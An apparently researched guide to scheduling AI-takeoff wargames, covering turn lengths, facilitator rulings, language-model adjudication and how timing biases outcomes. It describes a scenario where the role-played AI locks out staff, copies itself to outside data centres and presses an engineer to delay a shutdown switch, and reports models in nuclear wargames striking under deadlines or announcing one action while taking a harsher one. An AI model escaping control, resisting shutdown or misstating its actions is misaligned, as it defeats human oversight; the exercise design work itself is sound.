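The clock can also give the AI side an advantage. Breaking Defense's *Simulating a Super Brain* (2019) suggests using a chess clock to give one side more time per turn, which represents faster thinking. In the last two turns, the timekeeper can close the form to the human teams at minute 18, leaving the AI's players two minutes to read any orders their character could see.

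### Getting through the rulings in ten minutes

Ten minutes is the tightest allowance in the schedule. With nine or ten orders, the facilitator has about a minute for each and also has to notice when orders interfere with one another. Ten orders form 45 pairs to check, and fifteen, the most that Contrary's five teams can submit, form 105.

A limit on orders is therefore the best protection against delay. Without one, players take up time asking what they can do in a turn. The Endgame had no limit, and *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, a plan for a successor to that game, reports that players found it hard to tell what the game master would allow, such as whether they could build chip factories in Texas and do something else in the same turn.

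The facilitator can save more time by sorting the orders before ruling on any. An order that nobody opposes and that is almost certain to succeed gets a date on the project list. Only the three or four that conflict with another order or depend on luck get a discussion and a die roll.

Staff should time their rulings in advance. The War College aims to rehearse three to five working days before a game, which leaves time to change the plan, and Sentient Futures ran the *AI 2027* exercise once unchanged and once with a new scenario before its main game in Warsaw. The staff can write ten orders and time themselves ruling on them. If that takes 18 minutes, they can rule on only five or six in ten minutes, so each team should get one order.

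### Help from language models

Language models can take over some of this work. War Room (2025), the War College's online journal, reports that a few seminars used them in a three-day game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The turns also got shorter as the game went on. The first day covered six months, the second had two turns of a month each, and the third had two turns that together covered 72 hours.

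Each team ended a turn with a 30-minute briefing and a written plan, usually five to ten pages long. The instructors discussed the main results, then gave the plans to a language model, which looked for conflicts between them, recommended an outcome and drafted a timeline of events. In large-scale combat, the instructors decided who won and the model estimated the losses. One instructor told the students the major results straight away, and the rest of the staff delivered a detailed report 30 to 60 minutes later.

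So even with a model, the full report took about as long as a turn in this schedule, or longer. The division between a quick result and a later report is worth copying. At minute 30 the facilitator announces only what changes the teams' next decisions. The second facilitator hands out details, such as which officials resigned, on paper during the next talks.

A much faster exercise took place at the US Army's staff college in November 2025. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* reports that two groups of 16 officers completed nine turns in under three hours, while groups working by hand managed one or two. Turns took 15 to 25 minutes, and officers checked the model's rulings in huddles of 60 to 90 seconds. The article doesn't make clear whether each group completed nine turns or the two groups completed nine between them, which would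 halve the gain. Instructors and students who took part wrote the article, and they want the Army to adopt the method everywhere.

Running the exercise this quickly took preparation. The instructors had loaded the model with the scenario, military doctrine and tables of missile hit rates, and the students had two hours of training. The officers still had to correct the model, for example when it underestimated how many missiles the enemy would fire at once. A takeoff exercise has no equivalent of the missile tables, so a model's rulings there are only opinions.

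The model's answers also need to be short enough to read within the turn. At the staff college, they usually ran to 800 to 1,200 words. Reading 1,000 words takes just over four minutes at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute, so officers who checked the answers in 90 seconds must have skimmed them or divided them up. In a ten-minute window, the facilitator should ask the model for 200 words listing which orders conflict and what each side would notice, and then make the rulings. Staff also need to be able to work without the model. The War College's government-provided tool kept freezing and losing information, and the seminars moved to commercial ones.

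### When a turn runs 15 minutes over

If two teams dispute a ruling and turn 2 ends at 2.50 instead of 2.35, the staff can recover the time by cutting the turn 3 talks, the break and the turn 4 talks from 15 minutes to ten each. Turn 5 then starts on schedule at 4 pm. Rulings should keep their full ten minutes, since a rushed ruling is likely to cause another dispute. The break should last at least ten minutes because the staff need it too. The War College's project teams often meet during breaks to adjust the agenda.

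If turn 5 overruns, only 20 minutes remain for turn 6. The facilitator then limits each team to one order and allows eight minutes for talks, two for writing, six for rulings and four for narration. If less than 20 minutes remain, the staff should drop turn 6 and end the story on 20 May.

### When somebody tries to take over in the one-week turn

In turn 6, the AI might start by locking out the company's staff and copying itself to three outside data centres on the night of Tuesday 23 May. A week is far too long a unit of time for events this fast. Orders are in by minute 20, which leaves 15 minutes, so the facilitator settles everything up to Tuesday night and ignores the rest of the week.

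By minute 23, the facilitator has decided which teams would notice and told them. Those teams then have seven minutes on a timer to use their emergency orders, and the facilitator uses the last five minutes to settle the result. If the US government uses the cut-off switch, the facilitator rules on whether it works in time and rolls for any copies already outside. The facilitator has to end the turn by stating who controls which data centres, even if nobody yet knows who controls some of them. Reserving this time keeps the session from ending with an unresolved coup, as The Endgame did.

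Seven minutes are enough only if the odds are prepared beforehand. During turn 5's narration, the second facilitator can privately ask the AI's players what they intend and write down the odds.

The same procedure works for an attack by a government. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that races in their games often ended with the losing bloc using military action to stop the winner from deploying its most advanced AI. A Chinese strike on American data centres in the final week would need the same pause, timer and five minutes at the end.

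### When a team has nothing to do

The European players are the most likely to run out of things to do, because the story lasts eight weeks after 1 April and most of what a group of governments can order takes longer. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* reports that The Endgame originally had an EU team but dropped it, apparently because its players had found little to do.

The easiest way to involve an idle team is to make other teams need it. The company's new European data centre can require a permit that the European players can withdraw, or the inspectors may want the European testing team's results. This works only if the facilitator arranges it by turn 3, before anyone is bored.

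Another remedy is to give the European team a second job. In the large-scale game *Watch the Skies*, one player runs the global news network and writes bulletins from interviews with the others. From turn 4 onwards, two of the European players could do the same, using public information and what the other teams tell them. Their bulletin would open the next turn, which would save the facilitator a minute or two of narration. The third player would still handle the European team's order.

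### When the story ends two turns early

By 4 pm, at the end of turn 4, the US and China might have agreed to halt their largest training runs. That would remove most of the purpose of the two remaining turns. If research slows to its earlier pace, the next turn would run to the six-month cap and end on 6 November 2028, the day before the US presidential election.

That turn is worth playing because it tests whether the agreement holds. Deception was common in Intelligence Rising even after teams had agreed to slow down, and in Warsaw an agreement to pause AI development soon collapsed. The facilitator can ask each team privately whether it is keeping its word. The debrief then starts at 4.35, and the session either finishes early or has a longer debrief.

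If the AI has won by 4 pm, the players can vote on which earlier decision they would most like to change and replay that turn. They now know what the AI was planning, so a better result the second time is weak evidence of what they would have done without hindsight. But the replay lets them find out whether the alternative was possible. The staff should record the replay separately from the main story.

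### What to cut first

If the host can offer only four hours, the organizers should cut the early turns first. Moving turn 1 into the briefing saves 35 minutes. Each team chooses one slow project from a printed list, and the story opens on 1 September. Replacing turn 2 with a ten-minute fast-forward saves another 25 minutes. These changes keep the late turns and some record of what the governments prepared. An exercise about that preparation should keep the early turns and cut the one-week turn instead.

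Cutting turns may reduce learning less than designers expect. One person who played The Endgame for an hour and a half and an AI Futures exercise for more than six hours thought they had learned about as much from each. That is one person's impression, but Shamir and colleagues also drew their findings from exercises with only two turns.

The debrief keeps its 50 minutes because players learn most of the session's secrets only then. Until that point, the European players don't know that the AI asked an engineer to delay the cut-off switch, and the president doesn't know how close the engineer came to agreeing. Contrary Research gives every team a secret objective and reveals it at the end, since it might explain decisions that seemed irrational to other teams. Without the debrief, players would leave with a false account of what happened, and the organisers would have a list of decisions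 with few of the reasons behind them.

The debrief is also the easiest part to lose, because it comes last and every delay shortens it. The timekeeper should therefore stop the story at 5.10, even in the middle of a turn.

The AI's players speak first and have ten minutes to explain what they did and who could have noticed. Each of the other teams then has five minutes to name the decision it would change and explain what it believed at the time. The facilitator spends the next ten minutes reading out the events that nobody discovered and asking what the players would have done had they known. Players spend the last ten minutes, before anyone leaves, writing down their answers to the question the exercise was meant to address.

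## How choices about time can distort the results, and how to test for it

In their written answers, several players in the five-hour exercise may conclude that no government could have stopped the race. They may be right, but they might have signed a treaty under a different schedule.

### Conclusions that a schedule can produce

Turn length affects how risky it is to trust a rival. Suppose the US and China agree to halt their largest training runs, China stops, and the American company secretly continues at a progress multiplier of 10. Because all teams submit their orders simultaneously, the Chinese team can't restart its research until the next turn. The company gains two and a half years of research before China can respond if turns cover three months, but only 20 weeks if they cover two weeks. Three-month turns are realistic if China would need that long to notice the cheating. Otherwise,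 they make a pause look more dangerous than it would be, and if players refuse to pause, the report may blame their distrust when the refusal made sense under the rules.

A treaty can fail for reasons other than lack of time. In the session where China sought a pause, the late start was one problem and China's weak bargaining position was another. China couldn't even persuade trading partners such as Brazil to support its counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose the Americans. An earlier start might have solved the timing problem, but it probably wouldn't have strengthened China's position.

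Long turns can also hide who was ahead. Teams in Intelligence Rising often reached transformative AI simultaneously, leaving several powers sharing the lead. The early version used two-year turns, so a company 18 months ahead of its rival, a very long lead in a fast takeoff, could finish in the same turn and count as tied.

Players can seem to miss warning signs because of how they were briefed. If a three-month turn contains both a warning and the disaster that follows, players hear about both at once. If the facilitator reads out ten news items in five minutes, each gets 30 seconds. In either case, a report that "officials overlooked the warning" would be misleading.

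The end date can affect whether the AI wins. The five-hour exercise stops on 27 May 2028, so an AI that planned to seize control in 2029 would count as defeated or harmless. The exercise would have shown only that humans kept control until then.

A reader of an exercise report can ask the following questions.

| Conclusion in the report | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Nobody could stop the race | How much research could a cheating rival gain before anyone could respond? |
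| The treaty came too late | When did the story start, and how many turns did the negotiators get? |
| Officials missed the warning | How long did players have to read it, and could they still act on it? |
| Several countries reached the goal together | How much simulated time did that turn cover? |
| The AI won | How many orders did its players get, and did it win in the last turn? |
| Humans kept control | What was the AI still planning when the story stopped? |

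A report needs to give the start and end date of every turn for readers to answer most of these.

### What players do when they know the end is near

Cooperation in a long game depends partly on the threat of retaliation. A team that breaks an agreement in turn 3 can expect to suffer for it in turn 4. That threat disappears in the last turn, so players may take risks or betray allies when they otherwise wouldn't. Game designers call this an end effect. It can spread to earlier turns. If turn 6 is the last, a team that expects betrayal then has less reason to cooperate in turn 5.

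The coup in The Endgame may have been an end effect, since it came in the last round, when nobody could punish the players who launched it. They may also have run out of patience. In the five-hour schedule, everyone knows the story stops at 5.10 pm, so the AI's players have a reason to attempt a takeover in turn 6 even if a real AI would wait.

Ranking the winners makes this worse, because a team that is behind has nothing to lose by gambling. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* considers having no victory conditions, which would feel more scientific, but expects that players would find the game less satisfying.

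Another remedy is to end the game abruptly, as the board game *Scythe* does when a player meets the condition for ending it. Its designer wanted players to be able to end the game without their opponents making one last big move. *The End Is Nigh! Game End Dynamics and how to use them* (2018), an essay by a game designer, criticises this rule because some players get fewer turns than others. That problem doesn't arise in an exercise with simultaneous orders, so a facilitator could stop the story without notice after any turn. However, the players know when the room booking ends, and if the facilitator stops early, the organisers could miss the turn they most wanted to see.

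A game usually works better if the last turn has consequences. The facilitator can announce at the start that the staff will work out what happens in the following year and read it out in the debrief. A team that breaks a treaty in the last turn will then hear how its allies responded. In the debrief, the facilitator can also ask each team whether it would have given the same final orders with two more turns to play. The report should describe the world at the end of each of the last two turns, so readers can see which conclusions depend on the final orders.

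If China expects the US to reach superintelligence in a month, its leaders might take a desperate risk, and the exercise should let them. A deadline distorts the results when the players know about it but the characters they play don't.

### A deadline in a nuclear crisis game

The clearest evidence that a stated deadline changes play comes from games between language models. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes 21 games, totaling 329 turns, run at King's College London. In each game, two models led rival nuclear powers and chose their actions simultaneously from 30 options. Payne scored the options from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, with the first nuclear strike at 450. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the scores.

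Nine games had no deadline in the scenario and could run for up to 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the side holding more territory at that point won. Either side could also win earlier by gaining a decisive amount of territory. The table leaves out wins in games that a model played against itself.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average action score without | Average action score with |
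|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive under a deadline. The median of its highest action in each game rose from 175 (moving nuclear weapons forward) to 900 (between threatening to destroy cities and giving a final warning). On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it explained that "there is no future turn to recover," launched a limited nuclear strike, and won the game.

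The other two models barely changed their average actions, but Claude won far fewer games, largely because GPT-5.2 now struck late. In one game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint for weakness. A team's results in an exercise can therefore change with the schedule even if the team plays as before.

Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios, because each deadline came with a different scenario. The models read in one scenario that whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another that defeat would end their nation's independence. Either could make a player aggressive without a deadline. The mineral contest is better evidence for the effect of deadlines because its stakes were lower, and GPT-5.2 still used nuclear weapons in both of its games. But that contest was also winner-takes-all,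 and two games are very few.

The games without a scenario deadline still had a last turn. In one of them, Claude announced an action worth 175 but took one worth 850 on turn 40, the last turn the rules allowed. That looks like an end effect, although Claude reached exactly 850 in 10 of its 14 games and might have done so anyway.

### Time pressure on human players

Two sources suggest that the effect of time pressure on people depends on who is playing. *Patterns of cooperation during collective emergencies in the help-or-escape social dilemma* (2016) describes an experiment in which players could escape from a danger or first help others, which took time and made their own escape less likely. Under greater pressure, players already inclined to help tended to cooperate more, while those who put themselves first became more selfish.

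If that carries over to exercises, shorter turns could make one group more willing to sign a treaty and another less willing. An organiser who averaged the two groups' results might conclude that turn length didn't matter. But the experiment tested individuals making a quick choice, and a team negotiating for 15 minutes may behave differently.

*Reviewing Literature on Time Pressure in Software Engineering and Related Professions* (2017) cites a simulated project in which urgency made people more fearful and competitive, and led them to make unverified assumptions and concentrate too much on the technical solution. These are side observations, since the simulation's main purpose was to show that games are useful for research. A facilitator can easily check for unverified assumptions by recording how often teams ask for confirmation before acting on a report.

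### Short and long exercises

Organisers also need to know whether a longer exercise teaches more. The only direct comparison for AI takeoff exercises is the impression of the participant mentioned earlier, who tentatively suggested that The Endgame had taught them about as much as an AI Futures exercise more than four times as long.

This is very weak evidence. The participant apparently played the longer exercise first, which may have helped them understand the shorter one. The two games also had different rules and facilitators, and nobody measured what the participant knew before or after either one. Even if they were right about how much they learned, a session can teach a player a lot and still produce an unrealistic outcome.

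Organisers of a long exercise can collect better evidence with little extra work by asking everyone, after 90 minutes of play, to write a private answer to the question the exercise was meant to address, then asking again at the end and a month later. If few people change their answers after the first 90 minutes, the remaining hours probably added little on that question. This doesn't fully replace a comparison with a short exercise, because a designer with only 90 minutes would have chosen a faster schedule.

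### A test with two schedules

Organisers can test how much the turn schedule affects the results by running the same scenario with two schedules. The nine-month exercise described earlier, with five turns of 32 minutes each, is a convenient starting point. In one version, every turn covers just under eight weeks. In the other, the turns cover 16, 10, 7, 4 and 2 weeks. Both versions cover 39 weeks in 160 minutes of play.

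Everything else should stay fixed, including the roles, the progress multipliers, the lead times and the number of orders per turn. The staff also write a list of warnings beforehand and give each one a date in the story. The table shows how long players would have to wait before they could respond to three such warnings, assuming they hear about each one in the next briefing.

| Warning appears at the end of | Equal turns | Shortening turns |
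|---|---|---|
| Week 6 | 2 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Week 25 | 6 weeks | 1 week |
| Week 36 | no chance to respond | 1 week |

The shortening schedule works much better for late warnings and much worse for early ones. If players respond to the week 25 warning under only one schedule, the results don't support a claim that officials in general ignore such warnings.

Before the first session, the organisers should write down what they will measure. Useful measures include whether the rivals agreed to halt research and kept the agreement, how many warnings drew a response, how many simulated weeks each response took, and who controlled the most computing power at the end. Two people who didn't attend can score the sessions from a log that gives dates but no turn numbers, so they don't know which schedule produced it.

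Each session needs new players, because anyone who has played before knows which warnings are coming. The organisers should spread experienced officials evenly among the groups, then assign the groups to schedules at random. The staff will get better with practice, so they should alternate the schedules instead of running all the sessions of one first. They can't avoid knowing which schedule they are using, so they should write down the odds for the players' likely orders in advance.

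The main limitation is the small number of sessions. RAND ran its rogue-AI crisis four times and Two Moonshots six times. Suppose an organiser runs six sessions, three on each schedule, and three end in a treaty. Even if the schedule makes no difference, there is a 1 in 10 chance that all three treaties will occur under the same schedule. With four sessions, two on each schedule, and two treaties, the chance is 1 in 3.

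Detecting smaller effects takes far more sessions. If one schedule raised the share of sessions ending in a treaty from 30 to 60 per cent, an organiser would need about 42 sessions on each schedule to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. The total of 84 is nearly twice as many as the Intelligence Rising review covered. Half a dozen sessions can reveal a schedule that nearly always decides the outcome, but finding no difference in them would be only weak evidence that the schedule has no effect.

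### Automated runs

Language models can play many more games than people can. In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, built a system for this called Snow Globe. It automates games in which players can propose any action, whereas earlier automation mostly handled games with fixed moves (Hogan and Brennen 2024, *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*). Repeating a game many times shows the range of possible outcomes. With 200 runs on each schedule, an organiser could estimate how often games on that schedule end in a treaty to within about 7 percentage points.

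Designers should look first for results that the rules produce regardless of who is playing. For example, if no treaty takes effect in 200 runs with equal turns, the lead times may make treaties impossible. Designers can then fix that before inviting officials.

Rules set per turn need careful conversion when the turn length changes. In the simulation where models play the AI companies that made them, each turn covers a year, and each company takes up to two actions per turn. Investments return 10 per cent on the next turn, and the scores for a country's values can move by at most five points per turn. If a designer shortened the turns to three months without changing these rules, companies could take eight actions a year, investments would compound to about 46 per cent a year, and a country's values could shift four times as fast. Any difference between the two versions' results might then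 come from the unconverted rules.

In dozens of three-turn games of that simulation, changing the weights in the score heavily influenced the outcomes. Three turns were too few for its developers to draw conclusions about long-term behaviour. The companies' models also always told each other the truth, which made the games a poor test of whether a treaty would hold.

Results also depend on the model. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in testing, Mistral 7B, a small model, often leaned towards diplomatic negotiation even when that didn't fit the character it was playing. A larger model did this less. A designer using Mistral 7B might conclude that a schedule encourages treaties when the model's own tendency produced them. Payne also found that a deadline greatly changed one model's actions but hardly affected those of the other two. Any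 comparison of schedules should therefore use several models.

Models may not reproduce the ways people differ from one another. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared national security experts with language models in the same wargame about a US–China crisis. The two groups broadly agreed, but the actions they chose differed significantly. Giving the simulated players extreme personalities made no significant difference, and their discussions kept up what the researchers called a "farcical harmony". Brennan and colleagues, by contrast, found that assigned characters could significantly change how a game went. In either case, models that agree too easily would make a simulated cabinet reach decisions faster than a real one.

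Automated runs also can't show how many minutes players need for a turn, though they can help compare how many simulated weeks a turn should cover. A model answers in seconds whether the schedule gives a turn ten minutes or an hour, and it doesn't get tired, bored or anxious to finish. Organisers can limit how much text it writes, but that isn't the same as rushing a group of people who disagree. The designer of the successor to The Endgame more broadly doubts that 50 copies of an AI could stand in for "less-than-rational" people acting on emotions as well as incentives.

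Organisers can combine the two methods by running the automated games first, finding the schedule change that affects their outcomes most, and testing that change in the few human sessions. They can also mix human and model players in one game. Johns Hopkins APL (2025), a US research laboratory, built a wargame in which a person or a language model can fill any of the three seats. In a takeoff exercise, a designer could have people play the government and models play every other team, then compare the government's decisions with those from fully automated runs. If the people take twice as many turns to respond to a warning, the automated results are a poor guide to how much warning a real government would need.
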